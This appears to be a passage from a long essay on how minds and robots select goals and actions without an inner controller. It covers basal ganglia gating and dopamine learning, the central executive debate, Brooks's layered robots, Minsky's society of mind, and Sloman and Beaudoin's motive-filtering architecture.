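2. The 1 is still active when the model responds to the X and receives a reward. The learning mechanism can therefore associate the two, even though the 1 itself disappeared from the screen some time ago.
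3. After enough repetitions, the appearance and storage of a 1 produces a dopamine burst of its own.
4. This burst comes just after the gate has opened, in time to strengthen the Go connections responsible.

Storing a distractor tends to displace something useful and cause errors, so the model learns to keep the gate closed for a C. It also has to learn which stripe should store which item, so each stripe has its own adjustable connections.

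The rule that generates the bursts is PVLV, short for "primary value, learned value". As O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues explain in *PVLV*, one system handles primary rewards, and another learns the value of stimuli that accompany them. The primary system essentially uses a simple error-correcting formula:

change in V = α(r − V)

Here V is the expected reward, r the reward received, and α a learning rate between 0 and 1. Suppose α is 0.5, V starts at 0 and every reward is worth 1. The first reward exceeds the expectation by 1, the second by 0.5 and the third by 0.25. The burst at the time of the reward therefore fades as the reward becomes predictable, while the second system comes to produce a burst when the predictive stimulus appears. An older method, temporal-difference learning, relies on a consistent sequence of events to predict exactly when a reward will arrive. Hazy and colleagues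 found that it worked poorly in tasks like 1-2-AX, where the items come in an unpredictable order.

With this rule, the model learned 1-2-AX through trial and error alone. Studies of people also provide evidence that dopamine affects learning in the way the model requires. Parkinson's disease reduces dopamine, so Frank and his collaborators predicted that unmedicated patients would learn poorly from good outcomes but normally from bad ones. They expected dopamine medication to reverse the pattern, because it restores the bursts but masks the dips. Results from a choice task matched both predictions. In a second study, healthy volunteers took haloperidol at a dose low enough to increase dopamine bursts. They became better at updating memory with the relevant letters of an A-X task, but then had more trouble ignoring those letters once they became distractors.

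These experiments support the rule for training the gates, but they provide less evidence about whether gates can replace an executive. People can usually do a new laboratory task after a few sentences of instruction, whereas monkeys need months of training. Hazy and colleagues admit that neural networks have been closer to monkeys in this respect, or worse. In one simulation by the same group, a network practised each of several simple tasks on only some of the stimuli, for example 30 per cent, then had to apply it to the rest. Only networks with an intact prefrontal component and a gate generalised to a significant degree. This is promising, but following an unfamiliar instruction is much harder than naming the colour of an unfamiliar shape.

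Soni and Frank (2024) extend the approach in *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity*. They use reinforcement learning to adjust the gating strategies of a prefrontal and basal ganglia network so that it makes better use of limited storage. The network therefore controls how its memory is divided up, another job that a theorist might once have left to the executive.

### Where the goals and the reward come from

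The gating model has no source of motives. In 1-2-AX, the experimenter decides that an X after an A requires the right-hand key, and the reward enters the network as an external signal. A later version that performs several tasks also receives task instructions through a dedicated set of inputs. Another set can signal directly whether to store, ignore or recall an item.

Of the four jobs, generation happens outside the model. Evaluation begins with an external reward, which the dopamine system turns into learned values for stimuli. The gates carry out selection. Dopamine revises the gates and the learned values, but nothing in the model can revise what counts as a primary reward. The model therefore explains how the driver's intention to go to the supermarket could survive a conversation and influence her turn at the junction, but not why she wanted to go there.

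This gap is common in research on learning. Molinaro and Collins (2023), in *A goal-centric outlook on learning*, observe that computational theories often take goals as given, partly because experimenters usually supply them. Yet a person's goal affects what they notice, which actions they consider and which outcomes they find rewarding. On the same slope, a skier trying to find friends and one trying to win a slalom race look for different things and enjoy different results.

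Molinaro and Collins propose that people select goals much as they select actions, by estimating the value of each one. They admit this is somewhat circular, since goals determine what is rewarding and rewards determine which goals are worth having. The circularity need not be a problem if some values come from outside the loop. Molinaro and Collins trace the value of some goals to innate physiological needs, and find that people copy other goals from those around them. Neither source requires an inner agent who chooses the first goal. It is less clear how far these sources can explain the goals of someone who spends years writing a history of lighthouses.

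### A central selector among distributed bidders

In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) argue that the main function of these nuclei is to choose among systems that compete for control of the body. They imagine an animal that can feed, drink or escape, but only one at a time. A separate system controls each behaviour and produces a bid whose strength, or salience, depends on the animal's internal state and surroundings. Hunger and the sight of food both strengthen the bid for feeding.

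The systems could settle the competition by inhibiting one another directly, like Norman and Shallice's schemas. Each of n competitors then needs a link to every other, which makes n(n − 1) links. If each competitor instead has one link to a central selector and one link back, the total is 2n. For three competitors, both designs need six links. For 20, mutual inhibition needs 380 links and a central selector needs 40. Adding a twenty-first competitor takes another 40 links in the first design but only two in the second. Since neural activity uses a lot of energy, Redgrave and colleagues expect evolution to favour the design with fewer links, at least when the competitors are widely scattered through the brain. A separate selector can also change without disturbing the systems that control feeding or escape.

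The figure of 380 is correct only if every competitor conflicts with every other, and Redgrave and colleagues note that most people can walk and chew gum at the same time. If each of the 20 systems conflicted with only four others, mutual inhibition would need 80 links. The comparison also leaves out the wiring inside the selector. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that local circuits in the basal ganglia may use mutual inhibition to pick a winner, and these circuits could contain many links. Those links would be short, however, so the wiring argument is best read as a case for saving long-distance connections.

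A central selector needs bids in a common currency. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that the pattern of firing in a group of neurons could represent the action, while the overall intensity represents its salience. Evolution and learning would set the relative strength of different bids. A faint sign of a predator, for example, can interrupt a meal because natural selection has given such signs a large weight. The selector must also avoid dithering, in which an animal eats until thirst is slightly stronger than hunger, takes one sip and goes back to eating. Positive feedback to the current winner can prevent this by giving it a temporary advantage.

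The proposed mechanism is similar to Hazy and colleagues' gate. The output of the basal ganglia continuously inhibits pathways to the muscles, and selection lifts the inhibition from the winner's pathway. When experimenters used drugs to remove this inhibition from a midbrain region that controls orienting movements in rats, the animals seemed unable to resist turning towards anything that touched their whiskers and, if they could, biting it. When the inhibition cannot be lifted from any pathway, animals become almost motionless and only very salient stimuli can make them move.

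These findings show that the basal ganglia can permit or block actions, but not that they always make the comparison, since they could be carrying out a choice made elsewhere. *A Computational Model of Dual Competition* argues that the cortex also makes decisions and that damage to the basal ganglia does not always have devastating effects on voluntary movement. Redgrave and colleagues had allowed for something like this, as they never claimed that selection happens only in the basal ganglia.

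Prescott, Gonzalez and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, used a model of this kind to control a robot. The model selected actions effectively under a wide range of conditions, but when several options had high salience at once, the robot's behaviour began to disintegrate in ways that resembled the behaviour of animals in conflict. This result exposes a limit of arbitration, since the selector can compare the strengths of the bids but cannot determine whether the robot might satisfy two of them in turn.

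In this account, the basal ganglia arbitrate between the bids but do not generate them. Such a selector meets both conditions of the test for inner controllers, because it does far less than the whole animal does and engineers have built one.

### Whether the brain contains an executive

An arbitrator for actions still leaves open whether some part of the brain controls thinking in general. In *Control without controllers* (2016), Eisenreich, Akaishi and Hayden argue that neuroscientists have been too quick to assume that one does. The usual approach separates control modules from the processes they control. In a distributed system, the same components carry out the processes and control them, and control often emerges from simple rules for how the components interact. Eisenreich and colleagues draw their examples from social animals, including insects. A swarm of honeybees can settle on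 one nest site even though no bee has compared them all. Such examples show that a group can make orderly decisions without a controller. They don't establish that brains work this way, so Eisenreich and colleagues also re-examine the neuroscience of executive control.

In *A Working Memory System With Distributed Executive Control*, the psychologist André Vandierendonck replaces the central executive with three interacting components. An executive memory holds the task set, meaning the current goal and the settings for pursuing it. A collection of learned rules links conditions to actions, and an engine applies the strongest rule that matches the contents of working memory. Applying the rule either produces a movement or changes those contents, in which case a different rule may match next.

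Vandierendonck bases the model on two kinds of experiment. In task-switching studies, people alternate between tasks, such as judging whether a digit is odd and judging whether it is greater than five, and they respond more slowly just after a switch. In dual-task studies, people do two things at once and usually do at least one of them worse. The model can readily explain the slower responses after a switch, because executive memory has to replace one task set with another before the right rules can match. Although Vandierendonck calls control distributed, a single engine chooses every rule. That engine is an arbitrator, but the model avoids making it a homunculus by specifying how it works.

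Buehler defends a central executive system more modest than the one Baddeley's critics attacked. It allocates memory and processing resources through three functions: switching, maintenance, and inhibition. Suppose someone adds 123,145 and 224,187 while walking past the neon signs on Hollywood Boulevard. Switching starts the addition and later replaces it with something else. Maintenance keeps the numbers and the carried digits in memory. Inhibition suppresses the urge to read the signs.

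Critics had argued that the central executive doesn't exist because no single place in the brain contains it. In a 1993 review, Allport found that even directing attention involves parts of the parietal cortex, the frontal eye fields, the superior colliculus and the thalamus. Buehler replies that we should expect widespread activity if one region modulates many others, and he cites experiments that interfere with the prefrontal cortex and record the effects elsewhere. Cooling it in cats increases the brain's responses to sensory stimulation, which suggests that the prefrontal cortex normally dampens them. Cooling it in monkeys reduces activity in a visual area and impairs recall from working memory. Studies of people with brain damage suggest that the prefrontal cortex also strengthens the processing of whatever a person attends to.

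Stinson (2009), in *Searching for the Source of Executive Attention*, doubts that this kind of evidence can locate an executive. A controller must have connections to the regions it controls, but a region can have such connections without being a controller. Even if the prefrontal cortex is the only region with the right connections, we can conclude that the executive is there only if we already have reason to believe that one exists. Stinson also argues that the computer models offered in support either assume what they are meant to show or fail to represent attention as something an executive directs. The gating model arguably does the latter, because its attention results from competition among neurons, influenced by what the stripes hold.

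Buehler accepts that anatomy alone is not enough and says that behavioural evidence supplies the missing reason. His main evidence is a 2000 study by Akira Miyake and colleagues, who chose three tasks for each of the three functions. One of the inhibition tasks was the Stroop test, in which people name the ink colour of a word such as "red" printed in blue. They examined whether people who did well on one task for a function also did well on the others, and the scores supported three distinguishable abilities. Later work by Naomi Friedman and Miyake found that people who were good at resisting a current distraction also tended to be good at resisting a habitual response, but this did not predict how well they resisted information that used to be relevant. This contradicted earlier claims that one ability underlies all three kinds of resistance.

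These results are a good answer to Allport's complaint that the executive could explain anything, because they show that a theory of executive functions can be wrong. They are a weaker argument for a single system, because three mechanisms in different parts of the brain could produce the same pattern of scores. *Executive dysfunction as a transdiagnostic mechanism of psychopathology* also reports that characteristics of the tasks may account for part of the pattern. In all these tests the experimenter sets the goal, so the scores measure how well people carry out a goal but not how they come to have one.

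Recent animal research adds to the case against a single location. Park, O'Reilly Sparks and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive control of behavior and hippocampal information processing without medial prefrontal cortex*, report that rats can show cognitive control without the medial prefrontal cortex, which is evidence that at least some forms of control do not depend on it. This result has limited force against Buehler's position, because much of his evidence comes from cats, monkeys and people, and the prefrontal cortex of a rat differs considerably from that of a primate. Marche, Trudel and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction and functional specialization across a distributed neural circuit*, attribute macaques' flexible control of tasks to a circuit of interacting, specialised parts. Buehler could accept such a circuit as the executive system, since he doesn't require it to occupy one place.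 Eisenreich and colleagues would have a stronger case if the parts that exert control turned out to be the same ones that handle perception, memory and action.

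## Brooks's layered robots and Minsky's society of mind

It is hard to determine whether the brain contains an executive, but an engineer can build a robot without one and observe its behavior. Rodney Brooks (1986), in *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, described such a robot and concluded that it did not need a central control module. Marvin Minsky's book *The Society of Mind*, published the same year, applied a similar idea to people. Brooks wired the priorities among activities into his robot, whereas Minsky proposed that the parts of a mind compete, with the outcome depending partly on whether their subordinate parts are in conflict.

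### A robot built from behaviours

Most mobile robots of the time processed information in sequence, from sensing through mapping and planning to motor control, and could not run until every stage worked. Brooks divided the problem by behaviour instead. Level 0 keeps the robot from touching things, level 1 makes it wander, and level 2 makes it explore by picking a distant place that looks reachable and heading for it. He planned five more levels, but at the time he had finished only the first two and part of the third. Each new layer is added on top of the existing ones, which continue to run unchanged. Brooks called the design a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume (take over) the role of a lower one.

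Each layer consists of small finite-state machines, modules with a fixed list of states and rules for moving between them. The modules share no memory and communicate only by sending short messages along wires. A signal on an extra wire can inhibit a module's output, blocking its messages for a set time, or suppress a module's input, blocking the usual messages and taking their place. In both cases, the blocked messages are lost.

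Suppose level 2 is steering the robot down a corridor when a person steps into its path, ahead and slightly to the left. The numbers below are invented, but the wiring is Brooks's:

1. The Sonar module turns echoes into a map of nearby obstacles. Feelforce treats each obstacle as a repulsive force that weakens with the square of its distance, and adds the forces up. The total here is 0.5 backwards and 0.5 to the right.
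2. On level 0, Runaway receives this force and sends the Turn module a command to move directly away from the person.
3. On level 2, Pathplan sends a heading of "straight on" to the Avoid module. This suppresses the random headings that Wander, on level 1, would otherwise supply.
4. Avoid, also on level 1, treats the heading as a force of 1 forwards and adds it to the repulsion. The result is 0.5 forwards and 0.5 to the right, so Avoid sends Turn a command to turn 45 degrees to the right.
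5. Avoid's command suppresses Runaway's at the input to Turn. The robot turns 45 degrees, and the Forward module drives it on.
6. If the person then steps directly in front of the moving robot, a level 0 module called Collide sends a halt signal to Forward, and the robot stops.

When people walked in front of the robot in Brooks's trials, it took a detour but still reached its original destination. With only level 0 running, two people could herd it through doors and between rows of disk drives.

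Level 2 is the robot's most abstract layer, but it isn't a top-level controller. Its heading reaches the wheels only after Avoid has adjusted it, and none of the wires Brooks describes allows a higher layer to override the halt signal. Whether one module can override another depends on the specific wiring between them. Avoid can override Runaway, for example, but neither can override Collide.

The robot can abandon an unreachable goal without any part of it detecting that the goal is unreachable. A sonar error sometimes made it choose a destination behind a wall. As it approached the wall, the pull of the heading and the push of the wall nearly cancelled out, so Avoid sent no command and the robot stood still. After a few seconds, a module called Whenlook detected that the robot was idle and started a search for another corridor.

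### Whether wiring can be motivation

Pathplan's goal, an angle and a distance, specifies something to do, so it counts as a motive in a minimal sense. But nothing in the robot represents the aims an observer would attribute to it, such as keeping out of people's way, or how much those aims matter. By running a wire from Avoid to the input of Turn, Brooks himself made most of the decisions that the nursery robot leaves to its comparator. Only Avoid puts two demands on a common scale, by treating both as forces, and there too Brooks chose how strongly obstacles repel the robot.

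Brooks's robot therefore cannot return to a suppressed command later, as the nursery robot could return to its request to recharge after the rescue. The command is lost, and Runaway sends another only if the sonar still detects something. This works well enough for obstacles, because an obstacle that still matters is usually still there, but it fails when the sensors no longer detect the reason for acting.

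Herbert was a robot that collected soda cans. Bryson explains in *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* that when Herbert reached for a can, its arm blocked its camera. Its search behaviour would then have taken over, and it would never have picked up the can. To prevent this, grasping set timers that switched off competing behaviours for a while. The timers functioned somewhat like an intention, but the robot still had no record of what it was doing or why. Some of Herbert's successors kept such records. Polly, a robot that gave tours, stored its current destination and whether it was conducting a tour.

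The 1986 robot has motivation in a loose sense at most, because it cannot hold an aim without acting on it or compare two aims before choosing. It reacts quickly because it does not deliberate, but its designer has to foresee the conflicts. Brooks gives the example of a robot that inspects railway tracks and should get off them when it hears a train. In his architecture, the designer would have to think of trains, build a module that detects them, and wire it to override the inspection.

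### The difficulty of adding layers and goals

Brooks expected his design to grow easily, because each new layer could run on its own processor and the layers below would never need to change. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, reports that the design reached its limit with the robot Herbert. There was no record of Herbert completing a retrieval without a fault, and no later subsumption robot had matched its abilities. Gat quotes a 1991 critique by Hartley, who found that higher layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, so the layers can't be designed independently. Even a small change to the vehicle could require redesigning the whole controller. Hartley added that calling one behaviour "higher" than another is sometimes artificial, and that the lower one should sometimes take priority.

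With more goals, the designer also has to settle more priorities in advance. Twenty behaviours form 190 pairs, and which behaviour in a pair should take priority may depend on the situation. The computer scientist Pattie Maes argued that an agent needs several goals whose priority can change, and that subsumption allows only one goal. Bryson thinks that subsumption allows more than one, but that its fixed stack of layers is rigid enough for Maes's objection to stand.

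Gat describes two robots, Tooth and Rocky III, whose higher layers gave the lower ones input or advice instead of replacing their outputs. They fetched small objects and ran dozens of trials without failing, although Gat acknowledges that Herbert's task was much more ambitious. Letting layers cooperate made the robots more reliable, but their goals still came from the programmer, who had to rewrite a robot's program to give it a different task.

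### Builder and Wrecker

Minsky's theory also grew out of work on a robot. In the late 1960s he and Seymour Papert built a machine that used cameras and a mechanical hand to copy structures made of children's blocks. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) reports that they found no single method adequate even for tasks this simple. Minsky came to think of a mind as a society of agents, each simple enough to understand, which form agencies that can do more than any agent alone. Builder, for example, looks like a single agent from outside, but inside it is an agency that includes Move, See and Grasp.

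*Conflict*, a section of *The Society of Mind*, introduces a second agent, Wrecker, which knocks towers down. Wrecker conflicts with Builder when the tower is high enough for Wrecker but Builder is still adding blocks. Both work for a higher agent, Play-with-Blocks, which has won a competition with Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals inside Play. Play in turn competes with Eat and Sleep.

If the conflict continues, it weakens Play-with-Blocks, which becomes less able to suppress Play-with-Dolls and Play-with-Animals. If it goes on longer still, it weakens Play, and Eat or Sleep may take control. Minsky calls this the Principle of Non-Compromise. The conflict can end because the child goes to have a snack, without any part of the child's mind having to work out how high the tower should be.

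This is an ingenious way to avoid a homunculus, since a mechanism could detect a conflict between two agents without understanding what it is about. But it seems to work best when the activity doesn't matter much. If a child in a burning house can't decide between the stairs and the window, the conflict should not weaken Escape so much that Sleep takes over. An engineer would also need to know how quickly a conflict weakens an agency, how the agency recovers, and which agencies are exempt.

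Singh describes a more constructive version of the principle, in which a "mental manager" treats a conflict as a sign that the problem needs a different description. It brings in a third agent with another perspective, from which the conflict may disappear. This avoids the problem Brooks's robot had at the wall, where adding two opposing forces left it standing still. However, finding the right perspective is much harder than detecting a conflict, and a manager that could always find it would already have much of the ability the theory is supposed to explain.

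Minsky's B-brain is a more limited supervisor. It receives its input from another part of the brain, the A-brain, and has no direct connection to the outside world. The *Glossary of Terms*, which reproduces definitions from the book, compares the B-brain to a manager who doesn't understand the work. For instance, the B-brain might detect that the A-brain is repeating itself and interrupt it. A simple program could do that by counting repeated states.

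### Critics, selectors and six levels

In *The Emotion Machine*, Minsky expanded the supervisors' role. A critic recognises a type of problem, and a selector then switches on a set of mental resources that together make up a way of thinking. If a child's arch keeps collapsing because she has too little room, a critic might recognise the repeated failure and a selector might switch her from trial and error to planning. The switch can change goals as well as methods. Minsky says that when someone falls in love, it is almost as though a different program had started to run.

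Critics and selectors operate at six levels. Minsky (2005) illustrates them in *Levels of Mental Activities*, a draft chapter of the book, with the example of Joan, who is crossing a street on her way to deliver a report when a car comes towards her. She decides to sprint across, and afterwards remembers that she has an injured knee.

| Level | What happens in Joan's mind |
|---|---|
| Instinctive reaction | She hears a sound and turns her head. |
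| Learned reaction | She reacts to the oncoming car as a danger, which she had to learn. |
| Deliberation | She compares the likely results of crossing and retreating. |
| Reflection | She reconsiders the decision and finds that she gave too little weight to her knee. |
| Self-reflection | She judges that it was reckless of her to take the risk. |
| Self-conscious reflection | She wonders what her friends would have thought and whether she lived up to her ideals. |

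Brooks's levels differ in what the robot does, whereas Minsky's upper levels differ mainly in what the thinking is about. Reflection is about recent thoughts, and self-reflection is also about the person who had them. Minsky admits that the boundaries between these levels are indistinct. He answers the objection that a theory should have no more parts than it needs by arguing that trying to make psychology as simple as physics has harmed the field, and that an incomplete theory should leave room to expand.

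Minsky also accounts for the origin of the ideals at the top. As Singh explains, Minsky thinks people learn many of their goals from attachment figures, such as parents, whose opinion matters to them. When an attachment figure praises a child for solving a problem, the child looks for more problems of that kind, and censure has the opposite effect. This gives Minsky's model a way to revise its goals, which Brooks's robot lacks, without requiring an inner agent that already knows what is worth wanting. But the mechanism doesn't distinguish between good and bad influences. The same upbringing could give someone both an aversion to divorce and the values by which they later reject that aversion, so the mechanism doesn't answer Watson's question about which of them represents the person's own standpoint.

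### The case against a single Self

Minsky complains that the idea of a single Self stops people from asking hard questions. He argues that if a Self could want, feel and think for us, we would have little need for a mind. But if the mind can do those things by itself, the Self has nothing left to do. Either way, explaining how a person chooses a goal requires studying the processes that do the choosing.

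Minsky thinks the idea of a Self in charge is useful because it helps people hold one another responsible and lets them stop deliberating and act. He also suggests why people feel that they have such a Self. In his view, a person has many partial models of themselves, for example as a business partner, a family member or someone with a sore knee, and switches between them as needed. Some of these models represent the person as a single thing. This explanation is speculative, but it shows how the feeling could arise without a Self in charge.

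Minsky also gives two arguments against letting any one part of the mind take complete control. First, that part could ignore hunger and pain, and the person would soon die. Because no part has such control, people can't simply decide to persist and have to use tricks on themselves, such as threatening themselves with shame. Second, he argues in *Levels of Mental Activities* that if all control were in one place, a single mistake could be fatal.

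The argument from hunger is good evidence against a controller with unlimited power, but pain could override a controller that still makes the final decision on most matters. The argument from mistakes is weaker, because a central selector can have a backup. As Redgrave and colleagues pointed out, a central selector can also require much less wiring. Minsky accepts that a complex mind needs some way of managing itself, or it would jump aimlessly from one thing to the next.

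### Whether Minsky's upper levels bring a controller back

In Minsky's example, Joan thinks of her friends only after she has crossed the road. This timing counts against treating self-conscious reflection as the top-level controller, even though it judges a person's conduct by their ideals. Instinctive alarms such as pain or a loud noise can also interrupt the upper levels at any time. Minsky compares his model with Freud's, in which the ego settles conflicts between instincts and ideals. He remarks that the ego may represent itself as being in control, while a psychiatrist sees a battlefield.

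The machinery that runs the critics and selectors is a stronger candidate for the top-level controller. Several critics may respond at once, for example when a plan is failing and the person is also hungry, and something has to choose the next way of thinking. When simple rules conflict, Minsky suggests following a fixed order of priority, preferring the rule that worked most recently, or choosing at random. An engineer could build an arbitrator that uses any of these methods. But for difficult choices, he suspects that people use "more complex ways to settle conflicts", and the theory could again need a homunculus to explain them.

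Minsky also concedes that if this machinery broke down, the mind might become a disorganised cloud of inactive resources or get stuck in one way of thinking, which is close to the single point of failure he warned against. His theory therefore removes the Self but may still depend on a central mechanism for switching between ways of thinking. This mechanism could do much less than a whole person, which meets half of the test for inner controllers, but it won't meet the other half until someone specifies how it handles the difficult choices.

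### How much of the theory anyone has built

Brooks's theory ran into difficulties when it was tested in the laboratory, but most of Minsky's was never tested. Singh, who was sympathetic to Minsky's theory, wrote in 2003 that there had been few attempts to implement much of it, partly because the book presents its mechanisms in scattered fragments. The block-building robot was not a test of the theory because it came first and was a source of the ideas. Researchers did develop some parts of the theory. Derivational analogy, a problem-solving method, grew out of Minsky's proposal that the mind stores past solutions by recording which agents were active. The method retrieves the whole search that led to an earlier solution, including the dead ends.

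Singh also mentions a planning system by Maes that the society of mind directly inspired. Maes is best known for a network in which activation spreads between perceptions, goals and actions, and an action occurs when its activation passes a threshold. She opposed any hierarchy among behaviours because she believed it would create a bottleneck. Bryson reports that Tyrrell tested Maes's approach in 1993 on a simulated animal that had to eat, keep warm, avoid two kinds of predator, mate, and sleep at home at night. All the hierarchical designs he tried did substantially better. Maes's network tended to switch back and forth between related actions, and it was biased against the final step of a sequence, such as eating food the animal had found.

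This mildly supports Minsky, whose agencies form a hierarchy in which Play competes with Eat before dolls compete with blocks. Bryson later used a broadly similar design to get better results than Tyrrell in the same simulation. A few top-level activities have fixed priorities, and the highest-ranked one whose activation passes its threshold takes control. There is then further competition within that activity. Unlike Minsky's child, Bryson's simulated animal does not switch activities because two subordinates of the current one disagree. The priorities have to come from a programmer or from a learning process such as evolution.

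## Sloman and Beaudoin's three-layer mind

Bryson's simulated animal chooses by priorities that a programmer set in advance. An agent that can plan can also examine a motive before adopting it, and may decide against it. But this takes time, and other motives keep arising while the agent thinks. Herbert Simon discussed this difficulty in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition* (1967). The philosopher Aaron Sloman and his doctoral student Luc Beaudoin made it the starting point for a theory of the whole mind. Their theory is the fullest case for the view that motives, and control over them, are spread across an agent's parts.

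Beaudoin and Sloman follow Simon in stressing that people can consider only a few motives at once and often have to settle for a solution that is good enough. Because of this limit, an agent needs some way of determining which new motives may interrupt it. It would never finish anything if it attended to all of them, and it would miss emergencies such as a kitchen fire if it ignored them all.

### From a signal to a plan

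In the 1991 nursery, the nursemaid is a machine outside the play area that senses and acts through robot nannies. The nannies report babies that are injured, low on charge or close to a ditch, and any "thug" that has started hitting others in a crowded area. The nursemaid has to infer some problems itself, such as when a baby wanders into a section with no nannies to report it.

A single motive is easier to follow in the robot minder, which has its own wheels and battery. Suppose it processes motives as the nursemaid does. When a generator fires, the new motive gets an insistence, a quick estimate of its importance and urgency that determines how strongly it tends to attract attention. An attention filter blocks any motive whose insistence is below a threshold, which rises when the agent is busy with something urgent and important. The numbers below are illustrative.

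| Moment | Threshold | Ditch | Hungry baby | Battery | Motives that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet patrol | 0.4 | none | 0.5 | 0.3 | Hungry baby |
| A baby nears the ditch | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.3 | Ditch, hungry baby |
| Rescue under way | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | Ditch |
| Rescue over | 0.4 | none | 0.6 | 0.45 | Hungry baby, battery |

During the patrol, the hungry baby's signal passes the threshold and the minder starts planning a feed. The ditch signal then interrupts the planning. During the rescue, the hungry baby's signal grows to 0.6, which would have been enough a minute earlier, but it doesn't reach the planner. After the rescue, the threshold drops and the baby's signal passes. By then the battery has run down far enough for its signal to pass too.

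The filter can let through several motives or none, and a motive that passes gains only the planner's attention. The minder still has to assess it, accept or reject it, decide when to deal with it, and work out how. A comparator would instead have picked one motive at each moment and given it control of the wheels.

Beaudoin and Sloman distinguish goals that matter to an agent for their own sake from goals that matter as means. For example, recharging the robot is a means to keeping the babies safe. If a second minder were on duty, the babies' safety would matter just as much, but recharging this robot would matter less because the other minder could keep them safe.

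Urgency also comes in two kinds, terminal and gradual. Terminal urgency is the time left before it is too late to satisfy the motive at all. If the battery will be flat in 30 minutes and the charger is five minutes away, the minder must set off within 25. Feeding the hungry baby has gradual urgency, because the baby's distress grows the longer it waits. If the feed takes ten minutes, the minder should feed the baby first and then recharge, even though the battery matters more. If the feed takes half an hour, it should recharge first. Urgency doesn't always grow with time. Planting seeds is urgent in spring, pointless in late summer and urgent again the next year.

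The minder also has to consider the resources each motive would require and any opportunities to combine them. For example, carrying the baby to the charger and feeding it there would serve both motives in one trip. The minder could also reject a motive, for example because its records show that the "hungry" baby ate ten minutes ago. The hunger detector may fire again a moment later, so the minder must record which motives it has rejected, or it will repeat the same reasoning each time.

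The minder also has to schedule its thinking, which Beaudoin and Sloman call deliberation scheduling. When a baby is seconds from the ditch, the minder should use the time to plan a rescue, not to assess its drawbacks. It may have to carry out the first few steps before the plan is finished. It should abandon the plan if the baby turns round and crawls away. If the minder has put a plan aside, the plan's assumptions may no longer be true, so the minder has to decide whether to resume it or start again.

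In Beaudoin and Sloman's scenario, the nursemaid is considering a baby with a low battery when it infers that an older baby, which it values more, has disappeared. It asks every nanny for a view of its area, sets itself a reminder to send out a search, and returns to the battery problem. Meanwhile, a second baby's battery is also running down, and the nursemaid isn't paying attention to it. The filter protects the nursemaid's planning but also makes it neglect some real problems.

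### Why insistence has to be a cheap estimate

A more careful measure of insistence would seem to reduce that neglect, but finding out how important a motive really is requires the deliberation that the filter exists to protect. If the filter had to assess every signal fully before blocking it, the assessment itself would interrupt the agent. The problem resembles Ryle's regress, and a crude rule stops it, as the nursery comparator did.

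Crude rules produce errors. For example, the ditch signal measures only distance, so a baby crawling away from the edge produces as strong a signal as one crawling towards it. In *Mental Perturbance*, Beaudoin, Pudło and Hyniewska (2020) accept that insistence and filtering mechanisms cannot be perfect. In their example, a hungry agent detects a rare source of energy while under attack, and a motive to approach the source may arise without the agent's executive processes noticing it. An agent can therefore have a motive that it doesn't deliberate about, so a person's report of what they want may leave out some of their motives.

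Evaluation happens twice in this design, first as a quick estimate and then, if time allows, as an assessment by the planner. Insistence gives motives a common scale when they compete for attention, but Beaudoin and Sloman deny that a single scale is always available for the later assessment. One of their reasons is that people can act on considerations without numerical values. For example, a committee member who won't tolerate discrimination on irrelevant grounds may oppose a proposal as soon as he recognises that it discriminates. Another reason is that a single interval scale of goodness would make a person's ranking of goals transitive, so anyone who preferred A to B and B to C would also prefer A to C. They think human rankings are not transitive in this way.

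The second reason is weaker than it looks. In Ainslie's theory, rewards have a common scale at every moment, but their relative values change as they come closer, so someone whose choices look inconsistent over a day could have had an orderly ranking at each point. If Beaudoin and Sloman are right that goals are sometimes incommensurable, the planner has to choose between them without a common scale. They list what it should consider but give no general rule for the choice, so this part of the design is still close to the component that "works out what matters most".

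### The CogAff grid

The nursemaid was an early product of the Cognition and Affect (CogAff) project at Birmingham. Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, set out the project's general scheme for describing minds. The scheme combines the computer scientist Nils Nilsson's division of agents into three columns, for perception, central processing and action, with Sloman's division into three rows, for reactive, deliberative and meta-management processes. The resulting grid has nine kinds of component, and a particular animal or robot need not have all nine.

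An insect might have only the bottom row. Sloman's example is termites, which appear to build nests with ventilation and nursery chambers through reactions alone. Another animal might also have a deliberative row. Sloman suggests this row could have begun when evolution copied an associative memory. Animals would have kept using the original to answer "how shall I react now?" and gradually come to use the copy to answer "what would happen if…?" He calls this story highly speculative.

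The grid also shows why perception and action need their own layers. A planner can do little with patterns of light and dark, but it can use the information that a bridge looks rickety. In the minder, one part of vision might give the brake distances while another recognises that a baby is about to climb the fence.

Sloman accepts that reactions alone could in principle produce everything a human being does, but a mind built this way would have to store a separate reaction for every situation. He argues that evolving them all would take far more time, and a far larger brain, than a mind that can plan, and probably more of both than the physical universe could provide. This is a more specific reason for planning than the observation that people seem to plan. It also explains why Brooks's early robots could work well without planners and still be poor models of human beings.

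H-CogAff, Sloman's proposal for the human mind, has all three rows, together with motive generators, a long-term memory, an attention filter and one or more alarm systems. An alarm system receives information from many parts of the mind and can redirect the whole mind, for instance by making an animal freeze or flee. Alarm systems have to work faster than reasoning, so they rely on recognising patterns, and Sloman describes them as stupid but trainable.

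The highest layer also stores "personae", patterns of thought and behaviour that a person acquires from their culture and that different contexts switch on and off. A manager who bullies his staff may become servile when the owner walks in. The change of context activates a different set of standards and habits, much as one of Minsky's selectors activates a different way of thinking. As far as the design goes, no central controller decides to make the switch. The design does not specify how the mind recognises the context or what happens when two personae fit it equally well.

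### The Omega pipeline and its alternative

Many designs with the same three rows do have a top-level controller. In what Sloman calls an "Omega" architecture, information enters at the bottom on the perception side, climbs through the central column to a high-level decision-maker, and returns as commands that leave at the bottom on the action side. This route is shaped roughly like the Greek letter Ω. He cites a 1981 design by James Albus as an example and finds some similarities in later work on contention scheduling, the competition among routine actions.

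In an Omega minder, the ditch sensor would send its reading to a module that recognises the edge and sends a description of it to the decision-maker. The decision-maker would choose a rescue and pass it to modules that turn it into a route and then into wheel speeds. Each stage would have to wait for the one before it, and no conflict would be settled until the relevant facts had reached the decision-maker.

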